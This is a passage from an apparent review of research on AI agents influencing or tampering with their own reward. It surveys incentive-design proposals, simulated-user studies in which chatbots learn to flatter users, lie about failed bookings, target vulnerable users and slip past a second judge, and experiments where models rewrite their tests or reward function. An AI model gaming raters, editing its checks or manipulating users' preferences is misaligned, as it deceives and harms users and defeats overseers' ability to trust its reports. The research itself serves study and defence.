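Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Both versions also assume that the reward function scores states of the world, not its own future settings.

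### Grounding the reward in something out of reach

The first version resists the corrections it foresees, while the second accepts corrections without planning for them. Two other designs make the reward depend on something the agent can't affect, so the agent can plan for corrections without resisting them.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise R(s_t; θ), although it never observes θ. What the person says and does is only evidence about θ. The causal diagram has no arrow from this evidence to the reward, so the evidence affects the reward only by informing the agent's actions. The agent therefore has reason to make the evidence more informative, and falsifying it would only mislead the agent itself. In the grid world, the agent goes straight to the user.

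You'd usually want an agent to seek more information about what the user wants, but it could do so by interrogating the user against their will. A bigger difficulty is that designers must specify in advance how people's words and actions relate to what they want. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never sees the true reward. If the designers get the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

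In the *counterfactual* design, the agent uses the settings that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. No arrow leads from its real actions to those hypothetical settings. But the agent must be able to predict them, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the hypothetical case.

Tampering with inputs needs separate remedies. One is a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history and can withhold reward once the agent has tampered with its inputs, for example by putting stickers on its lens. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. However, their argument uses a function that rewards only that exact policy, and programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

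Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal is more practical. It scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera's picture, which cuts the route

action → camera → reward

An agent that sticks a fake diamond on its lens can still know where the real diamonds are, so it gains nothing if its reward depends on its beliefs. This design works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. The beliefs also come from a predictive model that may change, so the design needs the same kind of protection against the agent tampering with that model.

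### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines what it means for an agent to be unable to affect what it learns to value. Let h be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after h.

- A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only discovers facts about the environment. Each possible environment μ has its own fixed distribution P(R | μ), and P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).
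- A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over possible histories, is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point onwards.
- Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. A career as a banker earns 10 points by the banker's standard, and a career as a doctor earns 1 point by the doctor's standard.

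If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, though, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick the career by picking which parent to ask.

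Rigging can lead an agent to accept a worse result by every standard in order to be judged by an easier one. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point under either standard. Asking her is then worth 9 by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because it will then be judged by the banker's standard and score 9, whereas asking the father would mean being judged by the doctor's and scoring 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never makes such a choice if the process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the best policy will do so under at least one relabelling of the reward functions.

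Making a reward unriggable doesn't always remove the agent's reason to tamper with it. For example, an agent might play chess after a coin toss decides its colour. It normally earns a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to earn the point if the other side wins instead. The expected reward function is the same either way, because each colour is equally likely to be the one whose win earns the point. The agent will still choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

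The proposed remedy is to define the reward function by a counterfactual. Suppose you tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence what was written. If you refer instead to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. If you refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had you never switched the agent on, it again can't influence the contents. In theory, any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way.

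Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on each side. Agents lost 0.1 points for each step. The counterfactual agent's hypothetical policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy, judged by her answer.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
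|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

The third row is weak evidence for the remedy, because the ordinary agent does worse only if the mother's answer is taken as correct. The second row is stronger evidence. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking them. Until it asks, it gives itself half the banker's reward, for an apparent score of 4.9.

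These agents had very few possible worlds to consider, so predicting a parent's answer was easy. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a difficulty for defenders of the guidance analogy, who want to keep correcting the judge as the agent improves. To make the process uninfluenceable, developers must settle in advance how those corrections will work.

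### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises several of these designs. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what you want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The main example is people's preferences and beliefs. The agent's objective leaves out any reward the agent gains by changing the delicate part.

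Let z be the delicate part, and let z(ā) be how it would develop after some default action ā. The agent scores an action a by

U(a, z(ā))

so the action has its usual effects on everything else, but the calculation treats z as if the agent had taken the default action. This cuts the arrows from the action to z. Designers can estimate z(ā) by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how z normally changes, or by freezing z at its present value. If z is the reward function, freezing it gives present-reward optimisation, and simulating a trusted policy gives the counterfactual design.

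In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. A path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path. (One hopes that somebody else helps the swimmer.)

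The objective removes the reward for influence through z but doesn't forbid it, so the objective is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives any amount of random fumbling.

In their own experiment, stability did not hold, because users of a simulated recommender system became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change. Accurate ones caused more, whether or not the system gained from it, because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

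Designers also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate. In the experiment, preferences were delicate but loyalty to the service wasn't, on the grounds that good service may fairly earn loyalty. That distinction can be questionable, as with Oberman's advisor, which profits from making its user reliant. For effects that take more than one step, no experiment can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so developers also need a simulation or a good causal model of the person.

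### When the person's own standard can move

Most of these results assume that θ is fixed. That is reasonable if the worry is a bug in the reward code, but not if the agent talks to the person every day. To see what changes, let the agent's actions affect θ, and let θ affect φ through the person's feedback:

action → θ → φ

The table follows each design through the enlarged diagram.

| Design | Route to reward through θ | Consequence |
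|---|---|---|
| Present reward, planning for later changes | action → θ → later φ → later actions → reward | Reason to stop the person from changing their mind |
| Present reward, ignoring later changes | None | No reason to persuade, but side effects remain |
| Direct learning of the current θ | action → θ → reward | Reason to make the person easier to please |
| Counterfactual reward | None | Needs a model of how the person would have changed |
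| Path-specific objective | None, if θ is delicate | Needs a way to separate delicate beliefs from the rest |

Suppose an agent runs a company for shareholders who want only profit, but who would want something else if they saw evidence of heavy pollution. Under the first design, the agent has reason to hide that evidence, since new instructions would lead its later self to earn less profit. It can do this without tampering with any code or feedback form, and the shareholders' instructions are still sincere.

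The largest reversal is for direct learning, which protected the reward by tying it to the person instead of to a program. That protection works only while the person is harder to change than the program. Developers could tie the reward to the person's initial preferences (θ), but that brings back the risk of lock-in. Carroll and colleagues treat present-reward designs as versions of their initial-reward objective, and path-specific objectives as versions of natural-shift reward. The example of Derek the poet counts against both, because serving his initial preferences still changes them.

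The counterfactual design works in theory, but it needs data on how people's beliefs change, and collecting that data might mean exposing people to the manipulation that developers want to prevent. It also needs a safe policy for asking people what they want, but developers who already knew which questions were safe could ask them without the agent. Path-specific objectives have a similar problem because beliefs are closely connected. An agent that explains a company's accounts to shareholders must change some of their beliefs, and those beliefs affect what the shareholders want.

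A simpler proposal is to use each round of feedback to train a new agent from scratch. The people an agent has influenced then never reward that agent, so it can't gain reward by changing their standards. Anthropic retrained an early assistant this way for unrelated reasons. However, the method rules out detailed feedback during a task. It also doesn't restore the raters' old standards, so each new agent learns from people the last one changed, and standards could still drift over many rounds without any agent having an incentive to move them.

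### Two recent designs

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each step, plus an overseer's approval of how useful the step seems for later. The overseer must judge each step without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no control incentive over later states or rewards, including rewards that depend on a changed person. It still has a control incentive over the present approval, so it may mislead or flatter the overseer. They say the method can't solve sycophancy in individual replies.

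In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed the tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. With the new method, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the team had withheld.

Another experiment tested the causal explanation more directly. A model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality in the summary, and the new method prevented this. But the hints returned when the approval came from running a frozen model to see what decision would follow. The theory predicts this, because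 the approval again depended on the outcome of the summary.

With this approach, the agent won't learn good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. The approach also requires steps small enough to judge, because a long conversation treated as one step would give the agent plenty of opportunity for persuasion.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns present-reward optimisation into a working algorithm. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of value, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. If that estimate is always within ε of the true value, the algorithm never accepts an experience that makes the copy trained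 with it more than 2ε worse than the other.

In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the false reward. The method needs some initial data free of tampering, which for the grid worlds came from versions where the agent could not tamper.

One of the tests was a version of rocks and diamonds in which the reward function began correct and a switch corrupted it by making rocks worth +10. In the version that Everitt and colleagues used, the reward function began wrong and the user had to correct it. An algorithm that rejects experiences because they lead to worse results by its current values could therefore reject a valid correction, or feedback from a person who has sincerely changed their mind. Opryshko and colleagues assume a fixed intended reward, so their tests don't cover either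 case.

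## Training experiments with simulated users

A causal diagram can show that an agent would gain by changing its judge, but experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training teaches it to do so. Such experiments would be hard to justify on real people, so researchers have mostly used simulated users, which were at first a few equations and later language models. Three studies, from 2020, 2022 and 2024, shaped this work. They are now partly dated, because their models were small and newer experiments have tried similar ideas on other simulations and on real people.

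### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from a system that predicts what users will click. The system can become more accurate by learning about users or by influencing them. The paper uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data.

In their terms, an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. For example, a recommender might score better if it drove away users who are hard to predict. If it learns only from the current click, it gets no signal about this, so the incentive is present but hidden. Developers often rely on these incentives staying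 hidden, without realising it. The learning method hides them, so changing the method can reveal them even if the scoring stays the same.

The simplest demonstration is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the reward for each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

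Defecting always earns the agent half a point more at the present step but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. The learning rule counted only the present step's reward, so the agent should have defected. Cooperation is a bad sign here because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later circumstances.

Under ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel and a program regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and the learning rule stayed the same, yet large populations often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to keep cooperating played under better conditions, so they tended to score higher when the program compared them.

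A prediction task gave a similar result. The system guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random at the next step. This bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but makes the next step easier. Systems trained in large populations often learned to guess badly in this way.

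Companies that use live trials to choose between versions of a product run the same risk, even if they train each version to optimize only for the next click.

Population-based training revealed the incentive even when the program compared the copies at every step, so a longer view isn't the whole explanation. An agent that mostly repeats its last action will usually either cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0, or defect after defecting, which earns −½. Cooperating therefore appears better in its records, even if the training method ignores future rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed for this reason in 10 of 30 runs without any population. But those runs had a contrived start, and without its planted memory and fixed opening state, the Q-learning agents always learned to defect.

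The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its investment. In the two simple tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training. The main exception was that agents in small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the program compared them at every step.

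Context swapping failed in a more lifelike test, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system put an article at the top for a user, users of that type became more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Below about 60% accuracy, though, it caused less change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change. The copies of the user base grew different from one another, so what a learner had learned in one copy might not suit the next. Context swapping would suit a personal assistant even less, because users want the assistant to remember them.

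These users changed according to preset equations, so the study doesn't measure how much a real news feed changes its readers. It does show that two systems with the same score can differ in how much they change users, depending on how developers train them. Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't create an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive to preserve preferences is often preferable, since people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

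### A penalty for shifting preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to directly measure how a recommender changes users' preferences and penalize it for those changes. They represent a person's preference and each item of content as directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite.

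The simulated users began with preferences around 130°. They chose from the items the recommender offered and gradually adopted preferences that would make their expected feed more enjoyable. This rule adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement from them, especially near 270°. With a random feed, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement pushed them to 270° instead. An item at 270° scores 1 by the preferences of a user who has shifted there, but −0.77 by that user's original preferences, which were 140° away.

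A real platform can record users' clicks but not their preferences, so Carroll and colleagues had to estimate the shift in preferences. Their method needs a record of what users saw and chose, plus an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The formula converts this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices users made.

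Developers can then forecast what a new recommender would do before deploying it. They sample a feed from the new system, sample the user's choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. Two other networks estimate the user's initial preferences and what those preferences would have become with a random feed.

The penalty compares the user's actual preferences with two reference paths that the team calls "safe shifts": keeping the initial preferences, and changing as one would with a random feed. As before, let R(t; θ) be the score that a person in state θ would give step t. The penalised objective adds up the following over all steps:

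R(t; θ_t) − ν₁·[R(t; θ_t) − R(t; θ_0)] − ν₂·[R(t; θ_t) − R(t; θ_t^rnd)]

Here θ_t^rnd is the state the user would have reached with a random feed, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. Collecting terms gives

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)·R(t; θ_t) + ν₁·R(t; θ_0) + ν₂·R(t; θ_t^rnd)

The team weighted the three scores equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The recommender therefore has to please users as they are, as they were, and as they would have been. In the later DR-MDP paper's terms, this averages the real-time objective, the initial objective, and a version of the natural-shift objective.

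The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated users.

| System | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

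The long-horizon system without a penalty scores highest by its users' preferences at the time, at 7.49, but the same feed scores −0.08 by the preferences they started with. With the penalty, the two scores are 5.28 and 6.21. Their sum is weak evidence for the penalty, because the penalised systems trained on that sum, but the separate scores do show that users ended up with a feed they would have wanted at the start. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, although it is about 30%.

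Without a penalty, the system that looked only one step ahead scored 1.99 by initial preferences, much better than −0.08 but far below 6.21.

The systems in the table were trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. The penalised system did nearly as well when trained on the learned model of users instead, with true scores of 5.48 and 5.61. But the learned model overestimated the scores of the worst system, the long-horizon recommender. Its estimates were 1.28 instead of −0.08 by initial preferences, and 2.05 instead of −1.09 by random-feed preferences. The model still ranked the systems correctly, but an auditor who relied on it would have seriously underestimated the harm.

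The conditions were also favourable. Half of the data came from a system that showed a random feed 80% of the time, which gave the network plenty of evidence about the random baseline. A commercial platform would probably lack such evidence. The estimates were robust when the assumed choice formula was somewhat wrong, but got worse when it was further off. The team designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

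The DR-MDP paper, by some of the same researchers, later showed that each of the three objectives can fail when used alone. Their average does better in some of the paper's examples. Constant conspiracy content would score 100H − 200 by Bob's changing preferences, but −100H by his initial preferences and −100H by his natural ones, so a system maximizing the average would leave him alone. It would also stop pushing Derek into poetry if life as a poet made him miserable enough. But if Bob's new enthusiasm were more than about twice as strong as his original dislike, influencing him would raise the average over a long horizon.

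### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used conversations instead of equations. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Another copy of the same model played most of the users, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations.

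In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The program treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both before the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits such data because it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

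The team tried four settings. The last column sorts them by what happened to the user.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned | The user was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage it | Pleased |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals their politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Pleased |
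| Booking assistance | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking | Deceived, and sometimes changed |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that the user tries it | Changed |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and the theft a temporary loan.

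In the therapy and political settings, the users already had the wishes that the chatbot flattered. Each conversation ended after one reply, so the chatbot couldn't gain from any change in a user's standards. A false report of a successful booking also leaves the user's standards unchanged, and works because the user can't check it. Talking a user out of a trip is closer to changing their standards, because a user who no longer wants to go won't mind that the booking failed.

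Only the action-advice setting was designed to reward a change in the user. If the user tried the risky activity, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot's later replies. The judge would then have changed, in the sense that the same reply would score differently before and after the experience. But Williams and colleagues admit that this rule is unrealistic, and a good mood within one conversation is a small change. They describe their results as "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the chatbot mostly exploits flaws in how users already rate, although the mathematics would allow either description. The study therefore provides strong evidence about how a chatbot exploits its judge, but little about whether it changes the judge's standards.

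The study also provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would learn to influence a user slowly, for example by cultivating reliance over many exchanges, as Oberman's advisor does. All four settings used conversations of one or two turns. The team tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further.

The speed of the change is a problem for anyone relying on the behavioural prior. Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of the action-advice conversations. Picking the best sixteenth of a batch can make a behaviour at most 16 times as common among the positive examples. But if each new model copied those examples perfectly, five rounds could make the behaviour about a million times as common. A batch is too small to contain a one-in-a-million reply, so the chatbot probably became more indulgent step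 by step, with each round rewarding slightly more indulgent replies than the last.

### The vulnerable 2%

Therapy users probably wouldn't all reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided their simulated users into "gameable" ones, who did, and others, who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else sensible advice.

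Training on extreme ratings may help explain why so few users had such a large effect. If the gameable users gave the highest ratings in a batch, their conversations, 2% of the total, would make up about a third of the top-rated sixteenth.

The chatbot could tell the groups apart from notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on its advice. Commercial chatbots also keep notes on their users, though presumably they don't label them as gullible. In a follow-up test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned even faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. But these follow-ups used an even split between the groups, so the 2% result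 still depends on notes that more or less labelled the gameable users.

Standard tests missed nearly all of this. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. The tests contain no gullible gamblers, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular cue, though no attacker put it there in this case.

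Checking real conversations would work better, at least when the harm is obvious. If a chatbot mistreats every member of a 2% minority of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one case. But only the developer has those conversations, and the reviewer has to recognise the mistreatment. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) has since examined how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

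### Safety data and a second judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. In the therapy setting it made matters worse in one respect, because the chatbot scored better on the standard tests but treated vulnerable users much as before.

The other remedy added a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and vetoed harmful ones so the chatbot couldn't learn from them as good examples. The team tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

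The second judge failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and action-advice settings, it often missed the problem. In the booking setting, the second judge could see the failed booking and had been instructed to count hiding an error from the user as deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from taking the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A chatbot can learn to exploit a fixed second judge as well as the first, and in this case the second judge pushed it from deceiving users towards changing what they wanted.

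The team also gave a therapy chatbot a private scratchpad to reason in before it replied. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a man who had recently stopped using methamphetamine needed a little of the drug to keep his job, and that agreeing with him would keep him coming back. According to *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), such motivated reasoning can fool monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct.

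The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small chatbot. All of these models are now far behind the best available. The training method was meant as a stand-in for stronger methods, which Williams and colleagues expected to make manipulation more effective.

### Later experiments with misled customers

The researchers in that study had set up the simulated users to reward harm. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a less specialised audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, who chose between two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. El and Zou then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on whichever version the majority preferred.

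Training made harmful behaviour more common in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five kinds of behaviour in each of the two models. The increases were mostly small. The paper's most dramatic figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. These effects are much weaker than those in Williams and colleagues' study, which suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on what the raters reward.

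El and Zou also asked real people which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what the model had learned from simulated customers also worked on real ones. The researchers' checks found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, compared with 2.28% of the original's, so dishonesty can't explain much of their appeal.

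*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shopping assistant that knows the products' features while the customer doesn't. A simulated customer chats with the assistant, decides what to buy and rates the service. The true value of a purchase is −1 if the product lacks a feature the customer needs. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying nothing counts as 0.

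When the team trained Llama-2-7B on ratings that customers gave right after the chat, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value fell below zero. The assistant had learned, for instance, to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. To fix this, the team simulated what happens after the purchase and showed the customer the result before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and true value rose together, and both also improved in a study with real participants. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but it must not depend on what the assistant said.

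Hindsight ratings work well for deceived users, who can compare what they were promised with what they got. But they assume that users' preferences stay the same. A user whose preferences the assistant has changed will be sincerely pleased with the outcome. In the action-advice setting, the person who tried smoking and enjoyed it would also give a high rating in hindsight. The final-reward objective failed with Bob for the same reason.

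### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Experiments with simulated users can show that rewards from a few users can be enough for ordinary training to teach an agent a harmful behaviour. They don't measure how many real users would reward that behaviour, because the researchers choose the proportion of simulated users who do.

Changing only one detail of a simulated person is also harder than it looks. A prompt that calls a user gullible may lead the model to change other traits, such as the user's mood or education. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) even calls an experiment on people simulated by language models "an observational study".

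The best direct comparison of real and simulated users is in *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026). They asked 530 people in 52 countries to talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each of those people. On average, the simulated people ranked the chatbots much as the real ones did, with a correlation of 0.98 or more, but four chatbots are too few for a demanding test.

The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People's own ratings matched their first choice 69% of the time. This is a serious weakness for research on targeting, which studies how particular people respond.

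Real and simulated users rewarded sycophancy about equally. But the simulated users who held their own conversations were less fond than real people of chatbots that tried to form a relationship with them. Experiments with simulated users may therefore understate how much a chatbot gains by trying to form a relationship.

Kirk and colleagues had trained two of the four chatbots on ratings that real people gave in 2023. These two scored about half a point higher than the others for sycophancy on a ten-point scale and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking. Training on real feedback therefore changed the chatbots in the same direction as training on simulated feedback, but much less than in Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of ratings rather than in repeated rounds, and their raters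 were paid participants, few of whom were probably seeking permission to relapse.

The same 530 people also provide a little evidence on whether real judges' standards change. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people may agree too readily with their own past statements, and they can keep endorsing a principle while applying it more leniently. The study had no comparison group of people who had avoided AI.

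## Tests of whether language models tamper with their graders

When developers train a model to write software, they usually judge its work with test programs rather than human reviewers. If the model has permission to edit those tests, it can change the standard it is judged by without anyone's agreement. Researchers and AI companies tend to report this as "reward hacking", a term that also covers passing a weak test with a faulty program, which leaves the test unchanged.

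### The 2024 curriculum experiment

Denison and colleagues published the best-known early test, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in 2024. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a new task in which they could rewrite their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. The models did so less than 1% of the time. Neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

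A tampering rate below 1% is less safe than it seems, because the models had not yet been rewarded for tampering. If developers then trained them on the new task using Williams and colleagues' method of selecting examples, tampering that began at a rate of 0.5% could make up 8% of the examples after one round.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies, including the 2024 study. They advised caution about whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of the subject and would generalise. Their main criticism was that the training was artificial, and that a model might never meet such a curriculum of tasks in ordinary development. They accepted that models can tamper with rewards, but said it was uncertain whether models would do so under natural conditions. The criticism is fair,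 but the review only assessed studies found by August 2025, and several experiments since then have not used the curriculum.

### Models with access to their tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. The models had permission to rewrite the tests, but no prompt suggested doing so. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3.

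Training went through the same three stages in all five runs of each model. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but so badly that their programs failed the new tests too. For about the next fifteen steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time effectively, and tampering dominated the rest of training.

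Whether and how soon the models returned to tampering depended on how hard it was to earn points honestly. Phi kept solving the easier problems and never returned to tampering on them, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that each model could learn from, both models returned to tampering sooner. This is awkward for developers, who often want to train models on problems that the models can't yet solve reliably.

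The first stage also weakens the case for relying on the behavioural prior. A large share of attempts involved rewriting the tests from the first step, before training had rewarded it. Programmers often edit tests, so a model that has learned from their code will probably treat this as ordinary.

Wu and Tang also looked for patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation. The shortcut pattern correlated strongly with tampering, while the other two correlated weakly and inconsistently. This suggests that the models had found an easy source of points rather than formed a plan to deceive, but correlations with three chosen concepts can't show this conclusively.

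They concede that production systems don't normally let a model write to its tests, and that restricting permissions is simpler than anything they tried. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how well such restrictions work. Its agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and could edit the code that computed the model's score or train the model on the held-out test data. Training on the test data exploits the scoring code without changing it. In scripted attacks, protecting the scoring code stopped all the tampering but none of the training on test data. Blocking access to the data did the reverse, and the two defences together stopped both.

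Atinafu and Cohen also ran two open models without a script or any instruction to cheat. The agents tried to alter the evaluation in 50% of episodes and never touched the test data during training. Protecting the scoring code cut successful tampering to zero but made the median episode 25–31% longer.

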